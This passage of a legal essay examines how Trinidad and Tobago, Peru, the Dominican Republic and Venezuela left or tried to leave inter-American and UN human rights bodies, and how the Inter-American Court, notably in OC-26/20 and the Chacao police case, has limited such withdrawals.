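Haniff Hilaire's case shows why that might not have been enough. A court sentenced him to death on 29 May 1995, and his last domestic appeal failed in November 1997. The Commission adopted its report on the merits in April 1999, more than a year before the five-year limit. But it took the case to the Court, which gave its final judgment in June 2002, seven years after the sentence. Because Trinidad and Tobago had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, even a prompt Commission could not have guaranteed that the proceedings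 would end within five years.

### The notice year and the hangings

The Convention continued to bind Trinidad and Tobago until 26 May 1999. According to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Hilaire, Constantine and Benjamin et al. Case* (2002), the Commission asked the Court on 22 May 1998, four days before the withdrawal letter, to stop the state from executing several prisoners. The Commission had not yet examined their complaints. The Court's president ordered urgent protection on 27 May, and the full Court confirmed the order on 14 June with provisional measures, which are binding interim orders.

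Trinidad and Tobago did not attend the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' hearing in August 1998, relying on the condition it had attached to its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. The Court did not reject that condition until 2001. In May 1999 the state told the Court that the latest order from the Court's president was "ultra vires and void", meaning beyond his powers and without effect. On 25 May, the day before the withdrawal took effect, the Court extended its protection to twenty more prisoners, including Joey Ramiah. It issued two further orders after the withdrawal, on 27 May and 25 September. The Court later recorded that the state had failed to comply with five orders from 1998 and 1999.

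The Privy Council, which was part of Trinidad and Tobago's own legal system, had more success in delaying executions than the Inter-American Court, whose authority the state could dispute. In March 1999 the Privy Council ruled that executing prisoners whose international complaints were still pending would breach the country's constitutional guarantee of due process, and it stayed the executions in that case. It also struck down the 1997 instructions.

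Trinidad and Tobago hanged Ramiah on 4 June 1999, nine days after leaving the Convention. He was one of nine gang members it hanged over four days. On 28 July it hanged Anthony Briggs, whom the Court's orders also protected. The state had executed no one during the notice year, probably more because of the litigation before the Privy Council than out of respect for the Court's orders.

### The 2002 judgment and the cases that outlived membership

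The Court joined the cases of 32 prisoners, including Hilaire and Ramiah, and scheduled a hearing for February 2002. The government declined to attend. It wrote that it intended no discourtesy, but that the Court had no jurisdiction without a special agreement. The Court heard three expert witnesses in its absence and gave judgment on 21 June 2002.

The court found that the mandatory death sentence for murder violated the right to life. It also found violations of the rights to humane treatment, to a trial within a reasonable time and to apply for mercy. It ordered the state to abolish the mandatory sentence, retry the prisoners under the amended law, commute their death sentences whatever the outcome of the retrials, improve its prisons and pay compensation for Ramiah's execution.

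The Court based its jurisdiction on the exit clause, under which a state that leaves remains responsible for what it did before the exit took effect. It stated that all the facts of the case came before that date, which was true of the arrests, trials and sentences but not of Ramiah's hanging, which the Court also held to be a violation. His sentence, his complaint and the order protecting him all predated the exit, and by killing him the state ended any chance of a remedy. These are reasonable grounds for holding the state responsible, but they stretch a clause that covers only acts "taken by that state prior to the effective date".

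According to Helfer, the attorney general responded in July 2002 that the government would amend the murder statute, and that *Pratt and Morgan* would eventually prevent the prisoners' executions anyway. The promised reform did not end the mandatory death sentence, which the Privy Council upheld in 2022. A later order of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights listed the cases of the other 31 prisoners as still awaiting compliance. The Court monitored compliance for years, and a joint order on this judgment and a second case, *Caesar*, cites correspondence from as late as April 2015.

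Other complaints about events before the exit went ahead. The Commission received one petition on 13 May 1999, thirteen days before the state's membership ended, and sent it to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights almost four years later. More than twenty years after the exit, the Court found in *Dial et al.* that mandatory death sentences had violated the right to life of prisoners convicted while the Convention applied. Doughty Street Chambers' *Inter-American Court finds serious breaches of prisoners' rights in Trinidad and Tobago* notes that the state still owes reparation for these violations.

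Prisoners complaining about events after the withdrawal have had to rely on the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man, a non-binding text that the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights applies to members of the Organization of American States outside the Convention. In the case covered by the Commission's *Report Nº 50/02* (2002), lawyers invoked the Convention for a prisoner's arrest and trial, which came before the withdrawal, and the Declaration for anything after it. The Commission can only make recommendations under the Declaration, and it cannot take such a complaint to the Court.

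### Leaving the UN protocol in order to rejoin

The government could be more selective at the United Nations, because a state can leave the Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights while staying in the Covenant. Individuals can complain to the Human Rights Committee only if their state has joined the protocol.

Trinidad and Tobago gave notice that it was leaving the protocol and denounced the American Convention on the same day. It immediately rejoined the protocol with a reservation that barred complaints from prisoners under sentence of death about their prosecution, detention, trial, conviction, sentence or execution. A condemned prisoner therefore could not complain of a beating in custody.

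Leaving a treaty and rejoining with a reservation gets around the rule that a state can make reservations only when it joins. Each step appears lawful, since the protocol allows both withdrawal and accession. But if the combination is always acceptable, the timing rule has very little effect in any treaty with an exit clause. Nine European governments formally objected to the Caribbean states' moves.

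In *Kennedy v. Trinidad and Tobago* (November 1999), the Committee agreed to hear a condemned prisoner's complaint. It held that the reservation was incompatible with the protocol's object and purpose and severed it, leaving Trinidad and Tobago again subject to the complaints it had tried to avoid. The country denounced the protocol again on 27 March 2000, this time without rejoining.

*Kennedy* is a difficult case for a general presumption in favour of severance. Trinidad and Tobago had left the protocol specifically to add this reservation, which is very clear evidence of its priorities. Under Pellet's compromise, it would have had a strong case for rebutting the presumption. The Committee's decision also harmed people who were not on death row, since they lost a complaints procedure that the reservation would have left open to them.

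The Committee had reason to worry, however, that other states would copy the reservation. Guyana already had, and in January 1999 attorneys general from twelve Caribbean states had urged their governments to leave human rights agreements and rejoin with death penalty exemptions. If the Committee had accepted the reservation, other governments could have used the same method to block complaints from whichever group filed the most.

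Jamaica and Guyana acted against the UN protocol but chose differently from Trinidad and Tobago. Barbados is a useful comparison because it threatened to leave but stayed.

| State | Did *Pratt and Morgan* bind it? | UN complaints protocol | American Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinidad and Tobago | Yes | Left and rejoined with a reservation in 1998; gave final notice in 2000 | Gave notice in 1998; out from May 1999 |
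| Jamaica | Yes | Gave notice in October 1997; out from January 1998 | Stayed, without accepting the Court |
| Guyana | No, it ended appeals to the Privy Council in 1970 | Left and rejoined with the same reservation in 1999 | Never joined |
| Barbados | Yes | Stayed | Stayed, and accepted the Court in 2000 |

After Jamaica left the protocol, its death row prisoners petitioned the Commission in record numbers, so its exit mainly redirected complaints. Guyana acted after the Committee first decided against it, in March 1998, and recommended releasing two men from death row. Unlike Trinidad and Tobago, it remained in the protocol after *Kennedy*, although the Committee would probably treat its identical reservation as invalid too.

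### Had the commitments become too strict?

Helfer argues that the Caribbean states left because their commitments had become stricter than the ones they had accepted, which he calls "overlegalization". He compares treaties by how binding and precise their rules are and how much power they give to outside bodies. In his view, the Privy Council increased all three without any change to the treaties' text. It turned a general ban on inhuman punishment into a five-year deadline for executions, and it later stopped governments from executing prisoners while complaints to outside bodies were pending. In practice, recommendations that governments had been free to ignore could now block an execution.

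This changed the states' position in two ways. First, the deadline and the complaints procedures together came close to abolishing capital punishment, which the treaties allow. That is a reasonable grievance, because the states had never agreed to abolition. Second, the states could no longer get away with breaching obligations they had undoubtedly accepted, such as providing fair trials and decent prison conditions. That grievance is much less sympathetic. Helfer thinks the Privy Council might have avoided the backlash by ruling for Pratt and Morgan without setting a deadline for every later case.

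A simpler explanation is that these governments wanted to keep the death penalty and left bodies that obstructed executions. In a 1994 survey, 96% of Trinidadians supported capital punishment. Trinidad and Tobago and Guyana both tried to stay in the UN protocol for everything except the death penalty. Guyana is also the best evidence against Helfer's account as a general explanation, because it left after a single adverse decision even though *Pratt and Morgan* did not bind it. But support for the death penalty does not explain the timing. Trinidad and Tobago already had the penalty when it joined the Convention in 1991, and it tried several ways of staying before it left.

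Resentment of the Privy Council was real, but it explains little about the withdrawals, which others saw as a revolt against judges in the former colonial capital. The governments first tried to persuade the Privy Council, then left the international bodies instead of leaving it. Trinidad and Tobago was still sending its final appeals to London in 2022. Pressure from powerful states explains even less about the motive. Britain and the European Union wanted the Caribbean to give up executions, while the United States, which has the death penalty itself, did not protest against the withdrawals. The lack of American protest probably made leaving easier, but it does not explain why a government would want to.

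The comparison with Barbados supports a narrower version of Helfer's argument, in which a stricter rule leads a state to withdraw only if it affects many cases. Barbados faced the same five-year limit but had far fewer condemned prisoners. Around 1999, Trinidad and Tobago held 104 of the nearly 250 people on Caribbean death rows, and Jamaica held 47.

Jamaica may have stayed in the American Convention because it risked only recommendations, whereas Trinidad and Tobago faced binding orders from the Court. The Commission had asked for the first such order four days before Trinidad and Tobago's withdrawal letter. That timing suggests the Court played a role, but in the letter the government complained only about the Commission, with which it had been in dispute since 1997. Helfer himself warns against drawing firm conclusions from a region of twelve states, only three of which withdrew from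 any treaty.

### Executions and membership since 1999

Leaving both complaints systems did not bring back regular executions. The five-year limit came from the Privy Council's reading of the constitution, so withdrawing from treaties could remove one source of delay but not the limit. Domestic appeals alone could use up much of those five years, and Hilaire's took almost two and a half years after his sentence.

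In 2001, eleven Caribbean states agreed to replace the Privy Council with a new Caribbean Court of Justice, and many human rights advocates feared that hangings would increase. The new court's later resentencing order in Barbados suggests the opposite.

The death penalty is still a political issue in the region. The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Finding alternatives to the death penalty* (2026) appeared in October for the World Day Against the Death Penalty. Later that month, after the death of a six-year-old, Guyana's president, Irfaan Ali, called for a serious review of the penalty as a response to heinous crimes, according to Nation News' *President Ali calls for death penalty for heinous crimes* (2026).

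Trinidad and Tobago has not rejoined the American Convention. In December 2025 the official table still listed its denunciation and no later ratification. It remains a party to the UN Covenant and subject to other forms of review. The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *T&T to face scrutiny over emergency powers, detention in UN review* (2026) reported that a UN examination of its human rights record was due in November 2026, with submissions on prison conditions and other concerns. But that process does not restore the right to a ruling that individual prisoners lost through the country's withdrawals.

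## What limits has the Inter-American Court placed on leaving?

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepts that a state may leave the American Convention without permission, but it has restricted how a state can do so. In 1999 it ruled that Peru could not leave the Court while staying in the Convention. In *Advisory Opinion OC-26/20* (2020), the Court set out the duties that survive a withdrawal and urged the remaining members to scrutinise suspicious withdrawals. The firm limits come from the Convention's exit clause, Article 78, and from the rulings on Peru. Much of what the Court added in 2020 is guidance that governments can ignore without penalty.

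### Article 78 step by step

Under Article 78, a state may denounce the Convention after five years by giving one year's notice to the Secretary General of the Organization of American States, who must inform the other parties. The state remains answerable for violations it committed before the withdrawal took effect. The article does not require the state to give reasons, and it gives neither the Court nor the other parties a role in the decision.

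It is unclear when the five years begin. Under the Convention they run "from the date of its entry into force", which seems to mean the Convention's own entry into force on 18 July 1978. But the Court refers to "at least five years' membership", which suggests a separate wait for each state. Salas Cruz (2023), in *Denuncia de la Convención Americana sobre Derechos Humanos, retirada de Venezuela*, finds the Court's reading unconvincing, because the European Convention on Human Rights expressly counts the five years separately for each member and the American Convention does not. On that view, the waiting period was probably meant to give a new treaty some stability, and it expired for all states in July 1983.

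Salas Cruz's reading fits the text better. It would let a state give notice on the day it joined. Nobody has had to settle the point, since Trinidad and Tobago had been a member for seven years when it gave notice and Venezuela for 35. The question could matter if a state rejoined and soon wanted to leave again.

The one-year notice period starts the day the Secretary General receives the state's letter of withdrawal. During that year, people can still file petitions against the state, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights can order urgent measures. According to the Court, the delay stops a state under pressure from suddenly dropping its obligations or disregarding a ruling.

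The International Court of Justice has enforced a similar notice period against Colombia, as Salas Cruz recounts. Colombia denounced the Pact of Bogotá, a regional treaty on settling disputes, in November 2012, after an unfavourable ruling on its maritime boundary with Nicaragua. Nicaragua filed a new case before the one-year notice period ended, and in 2016 the court ruled that it could hear the case because the treaty was still in force when Nicaragua filed.

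A state can remain responsible for earlier acts long after the notice year ends. The Inter-American Court claims jurisdiction over acts committed up to the exit date, over acts that began before that date and continue after it, such as an enforced disappearance, and over the continuing effects of earlier acts. Jurisdiction over continuing effects would help explain why the *Hilaire* judgment covered a hanging that took place after the exit. But almost any later harm to a person convicted during membership could count as an effect of the conviction, so this ground for jurisdiction needs a limit, which the Court has not set.

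### Peru's attempt to leave only the Court

Peru accepted the Court's jurisdiction in January 1981. In July 1999 President Alberto Fujimori's government withdrew that acceptance with immediate effect but kept Peru in the Convention. Weeks earlier, in *Castillo Petruzzi*, the Court had ordered a new trial for four Chileans whom anonymous military judges had convicted of treason.

Peru wanted the withdrawal to cover pending cases that it had not yet answered. Two of these were awkward for Fujimori. In one, Baruch Ivcher had lost his Peruvian citizenship, and with it control of his television station, after it broadcast reports critical of the government. In the other, the *Constitutional Court* case, Congress had removed three judges who had ruled that Fujimori could not run for another term.

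On 24 September 1999 the Court ruled in both cases that the withdrawal had no effect. It reasoned as follows:

- A state can release itself from its obligations under the Convention only by a route that the Convention provides.
- Article 62, the clause on accepting the Court, provides no route for withdrawing an acceptance.
- Article 78 provides a way out, but only from the Convention as a whole.
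- A state that has accepted the Court can therefore leave it only by denouncing the entire treaty.

The Court also relied on the Convention's purpose. It said that a state that accepts its jurisdiction "binds itself to the whole of the Convention", and that a withdrawal would take an additional guarantee away from everyone the treaty protects.

The ordinary rule against denouncing part of a treaty gives this reasoning some support. But a state accepts the Court's jurisdiction by an optional declaration, and Jamaica is a party to the Convention that has never made one. Peru was trying to return to that position, which the Convention allows. To say that acceptance binds a state to the whole treaty assumes that the declaration can no longer be separated from the ratification, which was the point in dispute.

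States can withdraw their declarations accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, as the United States did in the 1980s. The Inter-American Court rejected the comparison with its own jurisdiction because human rights treaties protect individuals, as it had held in OC-2/82. That is a good reason to regard a withdrawal as harmful, but a weaker reason to read a ban into a clause that does not mention withdrawal.

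The Court could have protected Ivcher and the three judges without deciding whether a state may ever withdraw its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. Both cases had reached the Court before Peru announced its withdrawal, and a state should not be able to cancel a case by withdrawing after it has been filed. The Court could have ruled on that ground alone, or required a year's notice.

Under the broader rule, a state can leave the Court only by leaving the whole Convention. This should deter a government that values its membership, but a government that doesn't may leave both, and its people then lose the Convention's protections as well as access to the Court. The few cases include both outcomes, since Peru stayed in the Convention and Venezuela later left it. An AI treaty with an optional inspection body would raise the same problem unless its text made clear whether a member could leave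 that body and remain in the treaty.

The rulings also left open whether a state can reserve the right to withdraw when it accepts the Court's jurisdiction. Colombia, Ecuador, El Salvador and Mexico all did so, and the Court's wording in 1999 would rule out such clauses. But Peru's acceptance had no such clause, so the Court did not have to decide whether one would be valid. A state with one could argue that it had accepted jurisdiction only for a limited period, which Article 62 allows.

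Fujimori's government took no part in the two cases after the rulings. It fell in November 2000, and in January 2001 a transitional government declared that Peru's acceptance remained in force. The change of government seems to explain the reversal much better than the rulings do. The rulings mattered mainly because they kept the cases open, so the Court could decide both within weeks of Peru's return.

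### The Dominican Republic's challenge to its own acceptance

The Dominican Republic's executive accepted the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction in 1999. On 4 November 2014, the country's Constitutional Tribunal held in judgment TC/0256/14 that the acceptance was unconstitutional because the legislature had not taken part in it. The Inter-American Court had recently ruled against the country for expelling Haitians and Dominicans of Haitian descent.

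Peru had told the Organization of American States that it wanted to leave. The Dominican government sent no such notice, but the Dominican tribunal objected to how the country had joined. This went further than Peru's notice in one respect, because an acceptance that was never valid would also undermine the judgments the Court had already given.

The argument is weak in international law. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, a state can rely on a breach of its own treaty-making rules only if the breach was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance. The Dominican Republic had also been litigating before the Court for about a decade. In March 2019 the Court held that the tribunal's ruling did not affect its jurisdiction, and it continued to monitor compliance.

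The Inter-American Court of Human Rights drew on that decision in OC-26/20, where it warned states against using domestic procedures as a pretext for escaping existing obligations. It added that a state must denounce a treaty expressly and through the international procedure, so a denunciation cannot be inferred from domestic acts. This keeps the Dominican Republic formally bound. But a national court can still make international judgments very hard to enforce at home, and the government doesn't have to give a year's notice or announce that it is leaving.

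### Colombia's request and the call for public debate

In May 2019 Colombia asked the Court what obligations a state still has after denouncing the American Convention and then the Charter of the Organization of American States, the organisation's founding treaty. Venezuela had just done both, though Colombia did not name it in its questions. Salas Cruz notes that the two countries were in conflict along their border and that Colombia counted about 1.77 million Venezuelan migrants in 2019.

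Colombia had asked what other states must do when the departing state is committing serious and systematic violations. The Court dropped that condition and answered the question for departures in general. It also declined to discuss which bodies outside the inter-American system could still help the people affected. It received 57 written submissions, including one from Helfer, and adopted the opinion on 9 November 2020 by six votes to one.

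The Court first examined how governments decide to leave. It found that eight of the 25 states that have ever joined the Convention have constitutional rules on denouncing treaties. Seven of the eight involve the legislature, although Chile's president needs only its opinion. Argentina requires two-thirds of all members of each chamber, and Paraguay requires the procedure for amending its constitution, which includes a referendum. Guatemala leaves the decision to the president. Another twelve constitutions regulate only the approval of treaties, and five, all Caribbean, have no express rule on approval or denunciation.

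Based on this survey, the Court recommended that a state hold a "pluralistic, public and transparent debate" before leaving a human rights treaty and follow a procedure similar to the one it used to join. Lawyers call this matching of procedures the parallelism of forms. For example, if parliament had to approve the ratification, it should also approve the exit.

The Court said that debate before a withdrawal "must" take place, but called it only "appropriate" for a state to use the same procedure to leave as it used to join. It then confirmed that whether a denunciation is valid under international law depends on the two requirements in Article 78, the five-year period and the notice. A president who withdraws the country without consulting parliament may breach the national constitution, but the withdrawal can still take effect internationally.

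Requiring a legislative vote would slow a leader acting alone. It would offer less protection when the leader controls the legislature, as Fujimori did in 1999, when Peru's Congress approved withdrawal from the Court.

### Six circumstances that call for stricter scrutiny

The Court then told the other members to look more closely at whether a state is leaving in good faith if any of the following applies:

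- The state disagrees with a ruling by a supervisory body and plainly intends to defy it.
- It has suspended rights indefinitely, or threatens rights that no emergency allows it to suspend.
- Serious, massive or systematic human rights violations are taking place.
- Its democratic institutions are progressively eroding.
- An unconstitutional break has disrupted its democratic order.
- It is in an armed conflict.

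Members can rely on Commission reports and visits, the Court's judgments, election observers' reports, decisions of the organisation's political bodies, and information from the United Nations or independent national institutions.

Peru's attempted withdrawal in 1999 would count as defying a ruling. Trinidad and Tobago is a harder case, because it had a real dispute with the Commission over delay but also defied the Court's orders. The list gives no way to distinguish a genuine objection to the system from an attempt to escape it, and a government could easily have both motives.

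The Court also did not explain what happens when a denunciation fails this scrutiny. It never said that such a denunciation is void, and it accepted that Article 78 allows states to leave. The opinion therefore supports criticism and diplomatic pressure more clearly than it supports a claim that the state is still a member. In late 2025, however, the Court ruled on the validity of a denunciation in a contentious case (Hernández-Mendible, 2026).

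### What a departing state still owes

For the population, the main effect of a withdrawal is the loss of access to the Court for later violations. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights identified six kinds of obligation that a state still has if it leaves the Convention but remains in the Organization of American States:

1. The whole Convention applies until the notice year ends.
2. The state remains responsible for earlier violations, and must carry out the Court's judgments and any urgent measures ordered before it left.
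3. Other inter-American human rights treaties still bind it unless it denounces each one separately.
4. Principles that the Court has drawn from the Convention keep their effect in domestic law as standards for preventing violations.
5. The organisation's Charter and the American Declaration still apply, under the Commission's supervision.
6. Customary law, general principles of law and *jus cogens*, the rules from which no state may depart, continue to bind it.

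Article 78 requires the year's notice and keeps the state responsible for earlier acts. Under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention, the state also remains bound by customary law. In practice, this includes the prohibitions on torture, slavery and enforced disappearance. Other states have a duty not to recognise a situation created by a serious breach of these rules.

The claim about domestic law is the least secure. The Convention may well survive an international withdrawal in states that have written it into their own law. But the Court's footnotes quote Chile's constitution, under which a treaty stops having effect in domestic law once a withdrawal takes effect. Whether the Convention survives seems to depend on each country's constitution, which a general rule from an international court cannot replace.

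The Court also treats the American Declaration as a source of binding obligations, although states did not adopt it as a treaty. It reasons that the Charter binds every member to respect human rights and that the Declaration defines those rights. Even if this is right, the Commission can only make recommendations under the Declaration.

The Convention's two additional protocols, on economic and social rights and on abolishing the death penalty, caused a separate dispute. They have no exit clauses, whereas seven other inter-American human rights conventions allow withdrawal with a year's notice. The Court regarded the protocols as separate treaties and applied the Vienna presumption against withdrawal, so in principle a state could leave the Convention but not its protocols.

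Salas Cruz argues that this gets the relationship backwards, since states made the protocols under the Convention to add rights to it, so a state that leaves the Convention should leave the protocols too. Under a 2014 protocol to the International Labour Organization's convention on forced labour, a state that denounces the convention automatically denounces the protocol. But that example also supports the Court, since it shows that negotiators know how to link two exits when they want to. The death penalty protocol can also operate without the Convention, because a state can obey a ban on executions whatever else it has signed.

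A state that also leaves the Organization of American States must give two years' notice under Article 143 of its Charter. It then ceases to belong "after it has fulfilled the obligations arising from the present Charter". The Court preferred to read this as meaning that the Charter stops applying after two years but unfulfilled obligations survive, rather than that the state remains a member until it has met them all. These obligations include compensation the Court has ordered, because the drafting history did not limit the phrase to unpaid membership fees.

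### The collective guarantee

The collective guarantee is the Court's doctrine that all members share a duty to keep the human rights system effective. The Court had already used the idea in the 1999 rulings on Peru, and in OC-26/20 it applied it to withdrawals from both the Convention and the organisation. It set out five duties for the other states:

- They should object in good time to a withdrawal that fails democratic scrutiny.
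- They should ensure that the departing state does not consider itself free of the organisation until it has met its outstanding human rights obligations.
- They should cooperate in investigating and prosecuting serious violations.
- They should admit and protect people who seek asylum.
- They should use diplomacy to bring the state back.

Parts of the Convention lend some support to this view. A state that suspends rights in an emergency must inform the other members (Article 27). The Court must tell the organisation's General Assembly which states have not complied with its judgments (Article 65). The Secretary General must pass on every notice of denunciation to the other members. The Court argued, plausibly, that members receive this notice so that they can respond. But a duty to object goes much further than a right to be informed, and Article 78 does not mention such a duty.

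The table separates the treaty's text from the Court's additions.

| Matter | Convention text | What the Court added | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year's notice | Article 78 requires it | Nobody may infer a notice from domestic acts | Binding |
| Five-year wait | Article 78, apparently counted from 1978 | A wait that seems to run separately for each member | The clause binds; the reading is open to dispute |
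| Responsibility for earlier acts | Article 78 preserves it | Jurisdiction over continuing acts and lasting effects | Binding, with uncertain outer limits |
| Leaving only the Court | No provision | A ban, in the 1999 rulings | Bound Peru; strong precedent for others |
| Public debate and a matching procedure | No provision | A call for both | Urged, unless national law requires them |
| Scrutiny of motives | No provision | Six circumstances | Urged, with no stated effect on validity |
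| Objections by other members | A right to be informed | A duty to object | The Court calls it a duty, but attaches no sanction |

Whether the opinion itself binds anyone is disputed. The Court holds that its advisory opinions have legal effects for every member of the organisation, including states outside the Convention. *Advisory Opinion OC-26/20, Denunciation of the American Convention on Human Rights (2022)*, a case note published for the American Society of International Law, lists writings on the question, including a 2018 article by Eduardo Vio Grossi, one of the seven judges in OC-26/20, on the non-binding nature of advisory opinions. Either way, the Court can apply the same interpretation in a later contentious case, and that judgment would bind the state concerned.

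### The two dissents

Judge Eugenio Raúl Zaffaroni thought the Court should have refused to answer. His dissent opens by complaining that speakers at the public hearing had repeatedly referred to one concrete case (*Obligaciones en materia de derechos humanos*). According to Lixinski's *The 'collective guarantee' of international human rights* (2021), he also argued that a technical opinion on leaving treaties could not capture Venezuela's political situation, and that the Court would be unable to stop governments from using its words selectively in that dispute.

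The majority answered that real examples show why a legal question matters, and that citing them does not turn an opinion into a ruling on those cases. Lixinski adds that international courts routinely deal with one part of a larger conflict. Zaffaroni was right that the request targeted Colombia's neighbour, whose situation it closely described. But other states needed the answer too. Nicaragua, for example, denounced the organisation's Charter in November 2021, a year after the opinion.

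Judge Patricio Pazmiño Freire voted with the majority but dissented in part. He thought other member states' objections to a withdrawal should remain political and have no legal effect. He argued that the collective guarantee applied to compliance with the Court's judgments, not to a state's decision to leave, where it would invite governments to interfere in one another's internal affairs. He proposed that the Secretary General ask the Court for an advisory opinion whenever a state gave notice, so that judges could examine whether the denunciation was viable. He also wanted the Court's idea of democracy to include participation as well as representation.

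His proposal would at least have put the question to judges instead of rival governments. But it would also have given the Court a regular role in a procedure where Article 78 gives it none. Lixinski objects that the Court needs the support of states to influence the one that is leaving and to discourage others from following. He argues that without a link to the political bodies, the Court has no clear basis for supervising the guarantee.

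### Did the Court change the bargain?

The main criticism of the opinion, made by Salas Cruz, is that it requires states to justify leaving, which no state agreed to. States joined on the understanding that they could leave without giving reasons and that nobody would review the decision. The Court changed this by listing suspect circumstances and telling other members to act on them, although Article 78 has not been amended.

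Salas Cruz also doubts that keeping an unwilling member is worth the effort. A government that openly rejects the system will not comply with it, and its presence may weaken the system for everyone else. People in a country that leaves do lose protection, but on this view the remedy is a national constitution that stops the president from withdrawing unilaterally.

Lixinski offers a qualified defence of the opinion. Once a state has left, the Court has little power over it, so only other governments can apply pressure. He thinks a messy political process is better than a purely legal duty that nobody carries out. The opinion also acknowledged that the Court depends on states, at a time when several were unhappy with it. Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Paraguay had issued a joint statement criticising its reach.

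But Lixinski shares part of the worry. The Court called for examining how and why a state decided to leave, without specifying who should do this. He reads this as a sign that the Court may want to judge the legitimacy of withdrawals itself, which would expand its powers in the same opinion in which it asked states for help.

Salas Cruz's criticism seems right about the direction of the change but overstates its extent. He writes that members now have an obligation to stop illegitimate withdrawals, but the Court asked them to object, cooperate and negotiate. A state that gives proper notice can still leave after a year, however poor its reasons. The opinion changed more for the remaining members, because they had accepted no express duty to respond. They had also stayed largely passive during the earlier withdrawals, so the duty may have little effect unless governments choose to act on it.

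The criticism would be much stronger if the Court used the six circumstances to declare a properly notified withdrawal invalid. Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid this uncertainty by stating whether a departing member must give reasons, who may assess them, and whether a bad reason delays the exit or only justifies a protest.

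## Did Venezuela's second ratification undo its withdrawal?

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in August 2025 that it did. Venezuela had left the American Convention in September 2013. In July 2019 an interim government under the opposition leader Juan Guaidó ratified it again and backdated the ratification to the day of the exit. The Court held that the backdated ratification was valid, so the Convention has bound Venezuela without a break since 1977.

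The ruling gives people a route to the Court for abuses committed after 2013, but it relies on the consent of a government that never controlled the country. The government in control at the time rejected the ratification, and the one that took over in January 2026 has apparently not accepted it either.

### Two withdrawals and a return

Venezuela ratified the Convention on 9 August 1977 and accepted the Court's jurisdiction in June 1981. The New York City Bar Association's *Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024), an outside submission supporting the victims in the later case, counts almost 20 cases that the Commission took to the Court against Venezuela over three decades. The Court found violations in all but two. By 2012, only Peru had been a defendant before the Court more often.

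President Hugo Chávez announced in July 2012 that Venezuela would leave. He called the Court's decisions an attempt to "knock down Venezuela" and accused the Commission of campaigning against his government on behalf of the United States. He also accused the Court of supporting terrorism, after it ruled that June in favour of Raúl Díaz Peña, a man convicted of bombing diplomatic buildings in Caracas, over the conditions of his earlier detention. Trinidad and Tobago had left because one type of complaint took too long, but Chávez objected to the rulings themselves. The Organization of American States received Venezuela's formal notice on 10 September 2012, and the withdrawal took effect a year later.

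As in Trinidad and Tobago, older cases continued. In 2015 the Commission sent the Court a case about a man killed during a military exercise in 1998, and in 2016 it sent one about a woman's illegal detention in 2001, and Venezuela lost both.

The second withdrawal was from the organisation itself. In early 2017 the security forces violently put down protests over Supreme Court decisions that threatened the legislature's powers. When the organisation's Secretary General called for a special meeting on Venezuela, the foreign minister, Delcy Rodríguez, threatened that the country would leave if it took place. The member states agreed to convene their foreign ministers anyway. On 28 April 2017 Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, gave notice that Venezuela was denouncing the organisation's Charter, which requires two years' notice.

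Before the two years ran out, Venezuela had two rival governments.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 May 2018 | Maduro wins a presidential election that the organisation's General Assembly soon declares illegitimate |
| January 2019 | The National Assembly, where the opposition has a majority, appoints its own president, Guaidó, as interim president of Venezuela; the organisation's Permanent Council refuses to recognise Maduro's new term |
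| 7 March 2019 | Guaidó revokes the notice of withdrawal from the Charter |
| 10 April 2019 | The Permanent Council accepts the National Assembly's representative |
| 27 April 2019 | Venezuela leaves the organisation, according to Maduro's government |
| 15 May 2019 | The National Assembly resolves to cancel the 2012 denunciation of the Convention |
| 28 June 2019 | The General Assembly confirms the National Assembly's representative |
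| 31 July 2019 | Guaidó deposits a new ratification of the Convention |

The July ratification depended on the March revocation, because only members of the organisation can join the Convention. If Maduro's notice was still in effect, Venezuela had left the organisation three months before Guaidó ratified and was no longer eligible.

Guaidó revoked the Charter notice seven weeks before it was due to take effect. The Vienna rules allow a state to revoke a notice only before it takes effect, and the Convention's one-year notice period had ended in 2013, so the only option left there was to ratify again. The new document accepted the Court's jurisdiction back to 10 September 2013, "as if the denunciation made had never taken place" (English wording from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *I/A Court HR declares that the American Convention continues*, 2025). The organisation's General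 Secretariat informed the other members, none of which objected, and its official table has listed Venezuela as a party ever since.

### Who could bind Venezuela, and for which years?

Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can commit a state to a treaty without showing proof of authority. Under Article 8, an act by someone who could not represent the state has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. Neither article covers the case where two people claim to be head of state.

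Lawyers have traditionally asked which government effectively controls the territory. Maduro's met that test because it ran the police, the prisons and the courts, but many governments thought he had no right to a new term. OpenGlobalRights' *Beyond withdrawal* says over 50 countries recognised Guaidó, and asks whether a regional court could accept the acts of an authority that was democratically legitimate but lacked control.

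The backdating raised a separate difficulty because, under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not bind a state for events that ended before the treaty entered into force for it, unless a different intention is clear from the treaty or in some other way. The American Convention takes effect for a late joiner on the day it deposits its ratification, and Guaidó's was deposited on 31 July 2019. The American Convention has no clause applying it to earlier years, so any different intention had to come from Venezuela's own declaration.

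### The Chacao police case

The Court faced both questions in *Caso Chirinos Salamanca y otros Vs. Venezuela* (2025). It concerns how twelve municipal police officers from Chacao, in Caracas, were treated in detention between 2016 and 2018. The Commission alleged that Venezuela had violated their rights to humane treatment, liberty, a fair trial and judicial protection, as well as a separate regional treaty against torture. Savino (2025), in *Chirinos Salamanca v. Venezuela*, describes it as the first case before the Court about Venezuelan abuses after 2013.

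All of the alleged abuse took place after the withdrawal took effect and before Guaidó's ratification. The officers therefore needed to win on both Guaidó's authority and the backdating. If Guaidó could not act for Venezuela, the Convention did not apply. If he could but the backdating failed, it applied only from July 2019, after the alleged abuse.

As a fallback, their lawyers argued that the Court could still examine violations of the regional treaties on torture and on violence against women, which Venezuela had never denounced. The Court did not need to decide this.

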